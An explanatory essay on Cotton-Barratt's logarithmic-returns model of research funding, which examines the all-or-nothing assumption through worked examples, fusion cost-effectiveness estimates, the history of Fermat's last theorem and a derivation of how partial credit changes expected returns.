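# All-or-nothing solutions and partial progress in the logarithmic-returns model of research

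## What does the logarithmic-returns model assume about solving a problem?

The logarithmic-returns model is a rule for estimating how much good extra work on a problem will do when nobody knows how hard the problem is. It assumes that each doubling of the total effort spent on a problem adds about the same expected benefit. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 adds about as much expected benefit as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so one extra researcher-year does about a tenth as much good after 1,000 researcher-years as after 100.

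Funders and people choosing careers use the rule to compare causes. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* quotes the grantmaker Open Philanthropy as writing that it thinks of returns to grantmaking "as logarithmic by default". *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' career guide, describes the logarithmic shape as the most plausible and most widely used, though it adds that returns might fall off faster or slightly slower.

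The usual argument for the logarithmic-returns rule makes the strong simplifying assumption that a problem yields no value until someone solves it, when it yields all of its value at once. Many problems don't fit this assumption. A vaccine that protects half the people who take it is still valuable, and a cause such as global health is a large collection of problems of varying difficulty. Whether the rule still holds in these cases depends on which assumptions are essential to the original argument.

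### A threshold that nobody can see

The argument comes from a series of essays by Owen Cotton-Barratt of the University of Oxford, beginning with *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). His examples are building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture (an open question about prime numbers), creating a machine superintelligence and writing down a concrete description of human values. Nobody can say how hard these problems are, even to within a factor of ten. Giving a laptop to every child is also hard, but a competent planner could estimate the cost.

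The model is meant for problems that are one-off, meaning that answering the question a second time is trivial, and that have no good reference class. Proofreading a 100,000-word book, by contrast, is easy to budget for because it has many similar pages, and the slow ones average out against the quick ones. A research question may also break into smaller questions, but solving the first few may not help much in estimating the total difficulty, since one stubborn sub-question can account for nearly all of it.

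Cotton-Barratt then assumes that each such problem has a critical threshold, D, which he calls its difficulty. Total effort, R, is all the money or labour anyone has spent on the problem so far. The benefit is zero until R reaches D, when the full benefit, B, arrives at once. A graph of benefit against effort is therefore a single step at D.

The curve is smooth because we don't know where the step is. Suppose D has four possible values, 3, 30, 300 and 3,000 units of effort, each with a 25% chance of being right. Each value gives a different step graph. At R = 50, two of the four graphs have jumped, so the average benefit is half of B. Averaging the graphs at every value of R produces a staircase that rises by 25% of B at each candidate value. With forty equally likely candidates, the staircase has forty steps of 2.5% each. As the number of candidates grows, the steps shrink and the average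 approaches a smooth curve, even though each individual graph still has one abrupt jump.

At any level of effort, the expected benefit is B times the probability that D is no greater than R. The curve of expected returns therefore has the same shape as the forecaster's cumulative probability distribution for D. If a forecaster thought D equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10,000 units on an ordinary scale, each unit of effort would add 0.01 percentage points to the chance of success, and returns would be linear. Logarithmic returns therefore depend on a particular kind of uncertainty about D, as well as on the problem being all-or-nothing.

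The ignorance Cotton-Barratt has in mind is log-uniform: between a lower bound x, where a solution first becomes plausible, and an upper bound y, every doubling of difficulty is equally likely. The width of the range on a logarithmic scale is w = ln(y/x), where ln is the natural logarithm. For any R between the bounds, the chance of success is the share of that width which the effort has covered:

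chance of success by effort R = ln(R/x) / w

The slope of this curve is the marginal chance, the extra chance of success from one more unit:

marginal chance at R = 1 / (wR)

A doubling of effort adds ln(2)/w to the chance of success whatever R was to begin with, which is the logarithmic rule.

### A worked example

If x = 1 and y = 10,000, the problem could take anywhere from 1 to 10,000 units of effort to solve, and w = 9.21. The chance of success is 25% at R = 10, 50% at R = 100 and 75% at R = 1,000. Each doubling of R adds about 7.5 percentage points. An extra unit of effort adds about a tenth as much to the chance of success at R = 1,000 as it does at R = 100.

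These are forecasts from before the work begins. Once the work is under way and the problem is still open, the forecaster has learned something, because every difficulty below the effort already spent is now out of the running. Cotton-Barratt handles this by cutting off the left part of the range and scaling up the rest. After z units without success, the chance that the next unit will do it becomes:

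marginal chance after z failed units = 1 / (z ln(y/z))

| Total effort | Chance of success by then | Chance from the next unit, forecast at the start | Chance from the next unit, if the problem is still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 1.09% | 1.45% |
| 100 | 50% | 0.109% | 0.217% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 0.011% | 0.043% |
| 9,000 | 99% | 0.001% | 0.105% |

In this example, the updated figure is slightly higher than the original forecast early on, as Cotton-Barratt describes it, but it is twice as high by R = 100 and four times as high by R = 1,000. In the last row, the chance of success from the next unit has gone back up. With these bounds, that chance falls until z reaches y/e, or about 3,700 units, and then rises, because a forecaster who is certain that D is at most 10,000 must expect success at any moment as z approaches 10,000. Few people are that certain about an unsolved problem,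 so the upturn is best treated as a side effect of giving the range a hard upper limit.

The range also doesn't allow for problems that have no solution. Suppose the forecaster starts with a 50% chance that the problem is solvable, and keeps the same range if it is. After 100 units without a solution, the chance that it is solvable has dropped to one in three, and the chance that the next unit solves it is a third of the figure in the table, about 0.07%.

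The width of the range matters as much as its middle. In the worked example, increasing effort from 90 units to 110 adds only 2.2 percentage points to the chance of success, even though it passes the planner's single best guess of D = 100. If the planner could be sure that D lay between 30 and 300, the same increase would add 8.7 points. A wider range spreads the chance of success over more levels of effort, so any one contribution adds less.

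### Luck

If the threshold is fixed, luck can't affect when a problem is solved. Two teams that spend the same effort on the same problem would finish at the same moment, which is not how research works. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges this but expects that allowing for luck would change little.

*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) presents an economic model in which a solver thinks up approaches that may be valid or flawed. Effort on a flawed approach never succeeds. Effort on a valid one produces a breakthrough at a random time, and breakthroughs come faster if the problem is easy. Failure could therefore mean a bad approach or a hard problem, and Wu shows that the best policy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones. Under a fixed threshold D, by contrast, failure after z units of effort means only that D is larger than z.

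Suppose breakthroughs arrive at random, as in Wu's model, but there is no choice between approaches, and the breakthrough rate is distributed log-uniformly between one per unit of effort and one per 10,000 units. The chances of success at 10, 100 and 1,000 units are then about 31%, 56% and 80%. These are a few points higher than the 25%, 50% and 75% given by a fixed threshold, but each tenfold increase in effort still adds roughly 25 points. Cotton-Barratt's guess therefore holds up, at least for this simple kind of luck. The result depends on the wide spread of possible rates. With only two rates, easy and hard, as in Wu's own model, the chance of success would rise in two gradual steps.

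### Expected and realised returns

Expected returns are the average benefit a forecaster computes before the work is done, while realised returns are the benefits that actually arrive. For a single all-or-nothing problem, only the expected returns are logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt uses the terms *ex ante* and *ex post* for the two, and says that the expected benefit *ex ante* is proportional to log(R) plus a constant.

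At R = 100 in the worked example, the expected benefit is half of B because there is a 50% chance that the problem has been solved, yielding all of B, and a 50% chance that the spending has yielded nothing so far. Someone who funded only this problem would see no benefit, perhaps for decades, and then all of B at once.

The history of a single problem therefore provides little evidence for or against the model. For every value of D, the model implies a long stretch with no results followed by sudden success, and a problem still open at 1,000 units is in the quarter of cases that remain unsolved at that point. Realised returns can follow a logarithmic curve only across many problems. Cotton-Barratt argues that whole research fields often do follow one, provided no single discovery dwarfs the rest.

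### Why log-uniform, and what overrides it

Cotton-Barratt assumes that the forecaster has no good idea of the order of magnitude of D, which is weaker than assuming that anyone's beliefs are exactly log-uniform. His test for this is that there should be no difficulty X for which the forecaster puts more than 30% probability on D lying between X and 10X. The worked example passes, with 25% in every factor of ten. A log-uniform distribution passes only if its range spans a factor of at least about 2,150.

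He argues that beliefs that pass the test will usually form a smooth, broad hump when plotted against the logarithm of difficulty, because they draw on many pieces of imprecise evidence. Any short stretch of a broad hump is nearly flat, which on this plot means it is approximately log-uniform. The whole curve can't be flat, because the area under an endless flat line is infinite and probabilities must add up to one. So he replaces the hump with a box between two plausible bounds. In his example, the box is rarely off by much more than a factor of two over the central range. If the true belief is a hump, doublings near its peak are worth somewhat more than the rule implies, and doublings just inside the edges of the box are worth less.

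A different starting assumption gives nearly the same result. A forecaster who knows nothing about the scale of a problem should hold a belief about its difficulty that looks the same in any units, and after z failed units this leads to a Pareto distribution. The marginal chance is then α/z, where α sets how quickly the probability of very high difficulties tails off. Cotton-Barratt prefers the box mainly because people find it easier to name a plausible upper bound than a value for α. Both approaches give the same 1/z, which is somewhat reassuring.

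The logarithmic rule can fail when we know something about a problem's structure, and Cotton-Barratt's essay gives two such cases. In the first, a task combines a part of very uncertain difficulty with a predictable chore that takes 1,000 units. If we add this chore to the worked example, the first 1,000 units give no chance of success, and the next 100 raise it to 50%. In the second, a slow, repetitive method is certain to work at 100,000 units, and the only uncertainty is whether a shortcut exists. Returns may then look logarithmic over a long range, until the chance of success jumps to 100% at the end.

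He later called the model essentially an ignorance prior, a starting belief for people who know little about a problem's structure, which they can drop when they learn more. He gave the example of the COVID-19 vaccine. When the disease appeared, nobody had spent anything on finding and distributing a vaccine for it, so applying the rule mechanically would mean valuing the step from $1 million to $2 million as highly as the step from $100 billion to $200 billion. But as with the predictable chore, anyone could see in advance that $2 million would never pay for getting doses to billions of people. The extra $100 billion would have bought an appreciable chance of success.

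He qualified this by adding that early money can attract later money, in which case something like logarithmic returns may reappear in expectation. For COVID, however, the later money was clearly coming anyway.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Multiplying the marginal chance by a benefit makes it useful for comparing causes. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (December 2014), Cotton-Barratt compares doing a unit of research today with doing it a year from now. If the research would happen eventually anyway, doing it now gives a chance of having the solution a year sooner. He writes that chance as k/z, where z is total effort to date. If B is the benefit of having the solution one year earlier, the expected benefit of the extra unit is kB/z. For the log-uniform range, k = p/ln(y/z), where p is the probability that a solution turns up before total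 effort reaches y.

This formula corresponds to a framework that effective altruists had been using informally, with B as the scale of the problem, k as its tractability and 1/z as its neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines scale as how good it would be to solve the problem, and tractability (which it calls solvability) as the fraction of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem already receives.

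Under the logarithmic rule, doubling the work adds k times ln(2), so k matches the chance of success from the next doubling up to a constant factor. After 100 failed units in the worked example, k is 0.217 and the next doubling has a 15% chance of success. Cotton-Barratt (2016), in the talk *Prospecting for Gold*, describes the same factor as an elasticity: the proportion of a solution that a given proportional increase in work delivers. "Proportion of a solution" can have more than one meaning, but for an all-or-nothing problem it has to mean the chance of a complete solution. 80,000 Hours explicitly uses this meaning and scores a 10% chance of solving the whole problem the same as a guaranteed 10% reduction in it.

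Cotton-Barratt points out that because k depends on the logarithm of the upper bound, even large disagreements about the bound change k only modestly. Suppose one forecaster thinks the upper bound is 100 times the effort spent so far and another thinks it is a million times. Their bounds differ by a factor of 10,000, but their values of k differ only by a factor of three. Scale and neglectedness can easily differ between causes by factors of hundreds or thousands, so they will usually determine how the causes compare. He allows for exceptions, such as a perpetual motion machine, which has a p close to zero, and sending people to other stars, which is so certain to be hard that present effort hasn't yet reached the lower bound.

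The z in the formula is everything spent on a problem to date, but the scoring table in 80,000 Hours' framework uses annual spending. 80,000 Hours uses malaria to show how the relevant period varies. Bed nets wear out in about two years, so only spending within a two-year period counts, but a malaria vaccine needs inventing only once, so the whole history of research is relevant. If spending has grown at a steady rate for a long time, annual spending is proportional to the total. At 5% growth a year, the total to date is about twenty times the current annual budget. Annual spending is therefore a decent substitute for the total when comparing problems whose funding has grown at similar rates, but a poor one when comparing an old field with a new one.

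Cotton-Barratt tested the model on fusion power. He used a version of the formula for fields that other people also fund, which divides by annual spending. He assumed annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion from working fusion, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times what the world has spent so far. That gives about $22 of benefit for each extra dollar. He thought the modelling assumptions would usually cause errors of at most a factor of two or three. One assumption he lists is that the solution arrives all at once, so the model assigns no benefit to a reactor that is almost economically viable.

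## Which problems are worth nothing until they are finished?

The assumption that an unfinished solution is worthless fits some problems much better than others. It doesn't fit cash transfers to people in extreme poverty. As long as very many people are poor, each 1% of the money does about as much good as the previous 1%, even if the programme stops the next day.

A railway fits the assumption better. Track that stops short of the river carries nobody across it, so it isn't worth starting if the money is known to run out early. But engineers can usually estimate the cost to within a factor of two or three. If a line will take between 50 and 150 units of effort, the first 50 have no chance of finishing it and 150 are certain to, so the sensible choice is to pay for the whole line or none of it.

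Completing ninety-nine of the hundred steps in a proof doesn't prove the theorem, and the time needed to finish can be impossible to predict. In the 1630s Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Nobody in his time could have said whether a proof of this claim, now known as Fermat's last theorem, was six months or several centuries away. Andrew Wiles completed one in 1994.

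The logarithmic argument applies to a problem if it has no value until it is finished and nobody knows how much work finishing it will take. Only problems like the theorem meet both conditions, and even for the theorem, the first is less obvious than it looks.

### What partial work on Fermat's last theorem was worth

Mathematicians settled many special cases of Fermat's Last Theorem before Wiles proved it. An argument Fermat wrote down covers n = 4. Leonhard Euler published a proof for n = 3 in 1770, which contained a mistake that could be repaired with ideas from his other work. Sophie Germain ruled out one of the two possible types of solution for every prime exponent below 197. Ernst Kummer proved the theorem for a large class of prime exponents in 1847, and by 1857 he had covered every exponent under 100.

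These results had little value in themselves, and many leading mathematicians thought the same of Fermat's Last Theorem. Corry (2007) reports in *On the History of Fermat's Last Theorem* that Carl Friedrich Gauss had very little interest in it as an isolated statement, because he could easily invent many similar statements that nobody could prove or disprove. Leonard Dickson, who compiled a history of number theory around 1920, expected the theorem to lose its main attraction once someone proved it.

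Kummer's methods were much more valuable than the special cases he proved. An ordinary whole number breaks into primes in only one way. For example, 12 can only be broken into 2 × 2 × 3. Kummer found that this rule fails in some of the larger number systems that mathematicians were using to attack Fermat's equation, and he invented "ideal numbers" to restore it. Richard Dedekind and Leopold Kronecker developed his idea into algebraic number theory, which shaped much of modern algebra.

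*Euler Systems* (2024), from the mathematics research institute SLMath, gives the familiar version of this story, in which Kummer began investigating new number systems while trying to prove Fermat's last theorem. If that is right, a failed attempt at the theorem produced something worth far more than the theorem, and the all-or-nothing model is badly wrong about its standard example.

Historians have largely rejected this story. Kummer's main interest was in higher reciprocity laws, which concern whether one number leaves the same remainder as a perfect power when divided by another. According to Corry, Kummer considered Fermat's theorem a curiosity and published only two fairly short papers applying ideal numbers to it, compared with a long series on reciprocity. Lemmermeyer, in *Jacobi and Kummer's Ideal Numbers*, traces the key technique to lectures that Carl Jacobi gave in 1836–37. He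 finds that Fermat's theorem played no decisive role in Kummer's work before March 1847, when the basic theory of ideal numbers was about two years old.

The theorem probably deserves a little of the credit for the theory of ideal numbers. Kummer wrote in a letter (available in translation from the University of Oxford) that he had long been occupied with applying ideal numbers to the theorem. But that same month he told Kronecker that his proof was three days old and that he had just taken up "this old equation" again. Lemmermeyer thinks it plausible that Kummer had looked at the problem occasionally while developing the theory.

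In the model, a by-product counts as a return on effort only if the effort caused it. If Kummer would have invented ideal numbers anyway to study reciprocity, their value isn't a return on work on Fermat's theorem.

Much of the progress toward the theorem also came from work on other problems. In 1955 Yutaka Taniyama posed two problems that led to a conjecture about elliptic curves, a family of equations with no apparent connection to Fermat's. Gerhard Frey suggested in the 1980s that the conjecture would imply the theorem, and Ken Ribet completed the proof of that link in 1986. Wiles then proved enough of the conjecture to prove the theorem. Corry says that most of the twentieth-century work aimed directly at the theorem extended Kummer's methods and didn't lead to Wiles's proof.

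It is therefore hard to say how much effort the theorem took. The 350 years it stayed open are a poor guide, because few people worked on it seriously for long. Corry names only Germain, Harry Vandiver and Wiles as having given it a substantial part of their careers. A count of the hours spent on the theorem would still leave out most of the work on elliptic curves.

People who offered prizes for Fermat's Last Theorem also had to decide what partial work was worth. The Paris Academy decided in 1856 to give its prize to Kummer, who had neither entered the competition nor proved the theorem. The mathematician Paul Wolfskehl left a stricter prize in his will. *Prix Wolfskehl* (1908), the notice issued by the Royal Society of Sciences in Göttingen, promised 100,000 marks to the first person to prove the theorem and set no amount for special cases. Even so, the fund later paid Arthur Wieferich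 100 marks for his progress.

Proving Fermat's Last Theorem was close to an all-or-nothing problem. When an error turned up in the proof Wiles announced in 1993, mathematicians had no proof until he repaired it a year later. Work on the theorem did produce something of value before then, though probably much less than the story about Kummer suggests.

### What "percent solved" measures

The scale, tractability and neglectedness framework relies on the idea of solving a percentage of a problem. The percentages cancel when we multiply scale (often called importance) by tractability, so any definition of "percent solved" gives the same answer as long as both factors use it.

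For cash transfers the choice of definition hardly matters. For an all-or-nothing problem it changes both factors completely. Suppose a railway needs exactly 100 units of effort and has received 60. There are two natural ways to say how much of the problem is solved:

- **By effort**, the railway is 60% solved, and the next unit will certainly add another 1%. Tractability looks excellent, but the 61st percent has no importance, because a railway that is 61% built carries no more passengers than one that is 60% built. All of the importance is in the last percent.
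- **By benefit**, the railway is 0% solved. Progress would be very important, but the next unit produces none, so tractability is zero until the last unit takes the railway from 0% to 100%.

By either measure, each unit is worth zero until the last. Taking tractability from the first measure and importance from the second would wrongly value the 61st unit at 1% of a working railway. Even when both figures come from the same measure, the value of the next unit is a bad guide to whether the railway is worth building, so a planner has to look ahead to the point where trains start running.

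When nobody knows how hard a problem is, people often estimate its average importance and average tractability separately, then multiply them. This works only if the two are unrelated. Suppose a funder is equally likely to face an easy problem, worth $1,000 with a 99% chance of success, or a hard one, worth $1 million with a 0.1% chance. The average prize is $500,500 and the average chance of success is about 50%, which multiply to roughly $248,000. The true expected value is only $995, because the $1 million prize comes with the 0.1% chance.

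All-or-nothing problems are, by definition, worth nothing until they are finished. The next unit of effort will very likely produce no benefit, with a small chance of producing all of it. If we measure progress by effort, that unit counts as progress but is very likely worth nothing, whereas if we measure progress by benefit, it very likely achieves no progress.

80,000 Hours avoids these difficulties by counting a 10% chance of a full solution as 10% of the problem. But "tractability" then means how much the chance of success rises with extra effort, rather than how easy the problem is, and that rise depends on how much effort other people will make. For all-or-nothing problems, it is clearer to estimate the value of a solution and the chance that the extra effort is what produces it. Judgements about neglectedness can still inform the second estimate. For example, a promising approach that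 nobody else is likely to try suggests a higher chance.

### Best guesses of difficulty

A common argument for joining a cause is roughly that the problem is hugely important, the world is on course to fall just short of solving it, and a little more effort would be enough. People who make this argument treat the best guess of the problem's difficulty as if it were the actual difficulty.

The table shows how this affects a contribution of 20 units. It compares a planner who treats the best guess of D = 100 as certain with one who uses the earlier example's log-uniform range of 1 to 10,000.

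| Effort others will make | Total with 20 more units | Chance of making the difference, if D is exactly 100 | Chance of making the difference, if D is between 1 and 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70 | 0% | 3.7% |
| 90 | 110 | 100% | 2.2% |
| 200 | 220 | 0% | 1.0% |

In the middle row, which is the earlier example of going from 90 units to 110, the best guess overstates the value of the contribution by a factor of about 45. Anyone drawn to a cause because it seems to need one last push risks this error. In the other two rows, the best guess understates the contribution's value because it leaves no chance that 20 more units could matter. If others will make 50 units of effort, the problem is hopeless even with help according to the best guess, but it is the best opportunity in the table once we allow for the possibility that it is easier than expected.

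The correct figures are all small. Someone who contributes 20 units to a problem like this has at most a 4% chance of making a difference to whether it gets solved. Contributing can still be an excellent use of effort if a solution is valuable enough.

### Bringing a solution forward

The table treats a problem as either solved or not. But if other people will keep working on it, extra effort usually changes when the solution arrives, so the benefit can depend smoothly on effort even if the solution arrives all at once.

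A partial contribution to an all-or-nothing project can be valuable even when the project's difficulty is known. Suppose a railway will cost 100 units and others are paying for it at 10 units a year. A gift of 10 units lets it open a year early, and a gift of 5 units lets it open six months early, so each unit is worth a tenth of a year of train services. Returns to extra money are linear, even though a half-built railway is useless, because others will finish the line.

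Cotton-Barratt applies the same idea to research. Let R(n) be the amount that everyone spends on a problem in year n (as distinct from R, the total over all years), and suppose that the solution would arrive in year n. An extra dollar today means that total spending reaches the necessary level one dollar sooner. At a rate of R(n) dollars a year, that is 1/R(n) of a year. If having the solution for a year is worth B(n) in today's money, then:

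gain from an extra dollar, if the solution comes in year n = B(n) / R(n)

In the fusion example, where the world spends $5 billion a year on research, an extra dollar would bring fusion forward by about six thousandths of a second. If fusion power is worth $1,000 billion a year, having it that much sooner is worth about $200.

Nobody knows when fusion will arrive, if it ever does, so the next step is to weight the gain for each year by the chance of success in that year and add up the results. Cotton-Barratt makes three assumptions that simplify the sum:

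- Spending grows at a constant rate, f, so that total spending to date grows at the same rate.
- Difficulty is log-uniform between total spending so far, z, and an upper limit, y, with a probability p of success by the time spending reaches y.
- The benefit grows with the economy at a rate that cancels out discounting, so B(n) is the same amount, B, in every year.

Under the first two assumptions, each year covers an equal share of the range on a logarithmic scale, so the chance of success is the same every year until spending reaches y. That annual chance is about pf/ln(y/z). The gain from success, meanwhile, shrinks by a factor of 1 + f each year as spending grows, and adding up the shrinking gains gives about B/(R(0)f), where R(0) is spending this year. When we multiply these together, f cancels:

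expected gain from an extra dollar ≈ pB / (R(0) ln(y/z))

The growth rate drops out because its two effects cancel. Faster growth makes success likely sooner, but it also makes each extra dollar a smaller part of the budget when success comes.

For fusion, this is 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × ln(100)), which gives the earlier figure of about $22 per dollar.

If spending on fusion grows by 5% a year, total spending takes about 94 years to rise a hundredfold, and the chance of success is about 0.5% a year. The chance of success in the first year contributes about $1.06 to the $22 estimate. By year 50, annual spending has passed $57 billion, and the same chance contributes only 9 cents. Half of the $22 comes from the first 14 years, when fusion has only about a 7% chance of arriving. If physicists were sure that fusion was at least 14 years away, the estimate would therefore fall by half, even if they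 remained optimistic about the longer run.

An extra dollar spent today also saves someone else a dollar when the work is finished. Cotton-Barratt counts this saving but discounts it for the delay and for the chance that the other funder will spend the money less well. If spending grows at the interest rate and the freed money is worth 80 cents on the dollar, the saving adds about 9 cents to fusion's $22. The saving matters more for problems that are likely to be solved soon and have smaller benefits.

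The speed-up argument can also indicate how much a society should spend. A single funder who puts off a dollar of research for a year earns interest on it. In Cotton-Barratt's model, the funder should keep spending until that interest equals the expected gain from an earlier solution. The two are equal when total spending to date is kB/i, where k is tractability and i is the interest rate. With the fusion figures and 3% interest, this comes to about $3,600 billion. If spending has been growing at 5% a year, the total so far is only about $100 billion.

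Cotton-Barratt assumes that other funders don't respond to the extra dollar. The dollar is worth more than the formula implies if early work attracts more money, and less if other funders cut back in response. He also assumes that the benefit in a given year doesn't depend on how long the solution has been available. This might not hold for a vaccine, because ten years of vaccination could leave much less disease to prevent in the eleventh.

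### Deadlines

The speed-up argument fails when a solution is useful only before a certain date. Cotton-Barratt's example is a code-breaker who wants to read one message and has no other use for the technique. If the message concerns an attack on Friday, breaking the code on Wednesday instead of Thursday may be worth little, while breaking it on Saturday is worth nothing.

With a fixed deadline, the problem is all-or-nothing again. Suppose the railway that would open in year 10 is needed only for a single event, and a gift of 10 units would let it open in year 9. If the event is in year 15, the gift achieves nothing, because the railway would have been ready anyway. If the event is halfway between years 9 and 10, the gift is worth the railway's whole benefit.

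If the difficulty D is unknown, success depends on whether total effort reaches D by the deadline. The logarithmic rule then applies to the total effort everyone will have made by that date, and effort made so far matters only as part of that total. In this simple model, a unit of effort five years before the deadline is worth exactly as much as a unit on the last day.

The Wolfskehl prize had a deadline of this kind. Singh (1997), in *Fermat's Last Theorem*, reproduces a rule that the Göttingen society would accept no claims if it had not awarded the prize by 13 September 2007. Wiles collected the money in 1997, ten years before the deadline. Under the rules, an earlier proof would have earned him no more, but the prize had been losing value for decades. MacTutor's *27th June*, part of an online history of mathematics, puts the original sum at about a million pounds in today's money, but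 by 1997 it was worth only about 75,000 Deutschmarks. A benefit with a fixed deadline can therefore still depend on timing if it shrinks before the deadline.

The deadline is often uncertain. For example, a safeguard may have to be ready before the technology it guards against, as many people think is true of AI alignment, and nobody knows when that technology will arrive. When the deadline is uncertain, the expected benefit again increases smoothly with the size of the gift. Suppose the event for which the railway is needed is equally likely to happen at any time in the next 20 years. Opening in year 9 instead of year 10 then adds five percentage points to the chance of being ready in time, so the gift of 10 units is worth 5% of the full benefit. A gift of 20 units would bring the opening forward by two years and be worth 10%.

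## What changes when part of a solution already has value?

In the model so far, unfinished work on an all-or-nothing problem matters only because it lets someone finish sooner. But many unfinished solutions are useful as they stand. A translation program that gets three sentences in four right helps a tourist, even if nobody ever improves it. When a reader of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* asked whether plain success or failure was a realistic model of technical progress, Cotton-Barratt agreed that it isn't always a good one.

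For a single problem of unknown difficulty, partial value does little to make returns more linear, even though every unit of effort now produces some benefit. It raises the expected benefit at a given level of effort, but one more unit adds almost the same amount as in the all-or-nothing case until total effort gets close to the upper bound. The derivation below is original, not taken from Cotton-Barratt's essays, and readers can check it with basic calculus.

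### The credit function

Let u = R/D be the fraction of the necessary effort made so far. The credit function v(u) is the share of the full benefit that would remain if work stopped there. It rises from v(0) = 0 to v(1) = 1, then stays at 1. For an all-or-nothing problem, v is zero until u reaches 1. If the benefit grows in proportion to effort, v(u) = u up to that point, so half the effort yields half the benefit.

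Take a forecaster with log-uniform beliefs about D who wants the expected benefit at some R between x and y. If D is below R, the solution is complete and yields the full benefit. As before, the probability of this is ln(R/x)/w. If D is above R, the work is unfinished and yields the share v(R/D). Averaging that share over every difficulty from R to y, and writing u for R/D, turns it into an integral. With the full benefit counted as 1:

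expected benefit at R = (1/w) × [ln(R/x) + ∫ v(u)/u du, from u = R/y to u = 1]

The slope of this curve gives the marginal returns:

marginal benefit at R = [1 − v(R/y)] / (wR)

For an all-or-nothing problem, the marginal benefit is 1/(wR). Partial value changes this only through v(R/y), the share of the benefit already achieved if the problem is as hard as the forecaster thinks possible. If effort has reached 1% of the upper bound and the benefit builds up evenly, v(R/y) is 1%, so the next unit of effort is worth 99% as much as on an all-or-nothing problem.

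### Why the slope barely changes

Suppose a project that needs D units of work yields half its benefit at D/2 and the other half at D. If D is equally likely to fall in any doubling between 1 and 10,000, then D/2 is equally likely to fall in any doubling between 0.5 and 5,000. Each half of the benefit therefore has logarithmic returns, and the first half arrives one doubling sooner. Between 1 and 5,000 units of work, the total expected benefit rises exactly as fast as it would for an all-or-nothing problem.

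A benefit that builds up evenly is equivalent to very many small benefits, gained at 1% of the difficulty D, 2% of D and so on. Each arrives at a fixed fraction of D, which is unknown, so each has logarithmic returns.

The two cases give nearly the same expected benefit in the earlier example, where D lies between 1 and 10,000. At R = 100, the next unit of work on an all-or-nothing problem has a 0.109% chance of delivering the full benefit. With even credit, there is a 50% chance that the work is still unfinished. If it is, the next unit is certain to deliver 1/D of the full benefit, which averages 0.215%. The expected gain is half of that, or 0.107%.

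The height of the curve depends on how early the credit comes. The table uses v(u) = u² for late credit and v(u) = √u for early credit, so a quarter of the work yields a sixteenth of the benefit in the first case and half in the second.

| Total effort | Expected benefit, all-or-nothing | Late credit, v = u² | Even credit, v = u | Early credit, v = √u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 30% | 36% | 46% |
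| 100 | 50% | 55% | 61% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% |

Credit that accrues evenly raises expected benefit by nearly 11 percentage points over most of the range. An all-or-nothing problem would need about 2.7 times as much effort to reach the same expected benefit. But marginal returns at 10, 100 and 1,000 units of effort are still 99.9%, 99% and 90% of the all-or-nothing figures. Credit that accrues early lowers them further, to 97%, 90% and 68%, because even a very hard problem would have delivered a good part of its benefit by then.

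When part of a solution already has value, some of the benefit comes at lower levels of effort, but the total stays the same. Every column reaches 100% at 10,000 units, so with even credit the last tenfold increase in effort adds 15 percentage points instead of 25.

A funder choosing where to put the next dollar can therefore often ignore partial value, as long as total effort is well below the upper bound. But partial value matters in deciding whether to fund a whole programme of 100 units, because it raises the programme's expected benefit from 50% to 61% of B.

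Partial credit also removes the rise seen in the earlier results, where the next unit of work became more valuable again as unsuccessful effort approached the upper bound. After 9,000 units without a complete solution, the next unit on an all-or-nothing problem has a 0.105% chance of producing the full benefit. With even credit, it adds only 0.011% of the benefit, because the first 9,000 units have already produced at least 90%.

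### When a solution is still out of reach

Partial credit matters most when effort is below x, the level at which a full solution first becomes plausible. Extra effort there can't complete an all-or-nothing problem, so it adds no expected benefit. With even credit:

expected benefit at R, for R below x = (R/w) × (1/x − 1/y)

The benefit grows exactly linearly over the first 1,000 units. If a problem could take anywhere from 1,000 units to 10 million, w is still 9.21, and each of the first 1,000 units adds about 0.011% of the full benefit. Together they add nearly 11%.

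Cotton-Barratt treats sending people to other stars as an exception because a solution is still out of reach. The problem looks more tractable if partial solutions have value.

People are often in this position even after years of work, because they can tell that a solution isn't close. Cotton-Barratt points out that someone with no good idea of how hard fusion is can still be almost certain that an extra $100 today won't solve it today. Suppose that after 100 units in the standard example, researchers can see that they need at least 100 more, so D lies between 200 and 10,000. If the problem is all-or-nothing, the next 100 units can't produce any benefit on their own. With even credit, each of those units adds the same amount, about 0.125% of the full benefit.

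Cotton-Barratt argues that this stretch of near-certain failure has little effect on the value of extra effort, since that value depends on the difference the effort makes in the long run. This is a good reply if other people will carry on with the work, because effort today still brings the eventual solution forward. It is weaker if the work might stop, because the value of partial progress may then be the only return anyone gets.

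### Credit for each doubling

The slope stays the same only because credit depends on the fraction of the necessary effort completed. Some kinds of progress depend on the number of doublings instead. Cotton-Barratt notes that each doubling in the production of a good tends to cut its cost by a fixed percentage. If each cut is equally valuable, a programme working towards a target cost gets the same credit for each doubling along the way.

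In this case the credit is ln(R/x)/ln(D/x). If a problem will take D = 10,000 units and x = 1, the first R = 100 units receive half the credit, compared with 1% if credit were divided evenly among all the units.

Let L = ln(R/x), so that L rises by the same amount with each doubling. Averaging over the log-uniform range gives:

expected benefit = (L/w) × [1 + ln(w/L)]

benefit added per unit of L = ln(w/L) / w

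The benefit added per unit of L is always 1/w for an all-or-nothing problem, but it keeps falling as L grows when part of a solution already has value, so returns diminish faster than logarithmically. In the standard example, the four tenfold increases from 1 unit to 10,000 add about 60, 25, 12 and 3 percentage points, compared with 25 points each for an all-or-nothing problem. The next unit is worth more than it would be under the logarithmic rule until R is about 30, but by R = 1,000 it is worth only 29% as much as under that rule.

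Late effort is worth less because, by then, work on even the hardest version of the problem has already produced most of its benefit. A funder who applied the logarithmic rule to such a problem would overinvest in it once it was well established.

### By-products

Research can also produce benefits that don't depend on how close the solution is, such as trained researchers, instruments and methods that other fields can use. As with Kummer's ideal numbers, these count only if the effort caused them.

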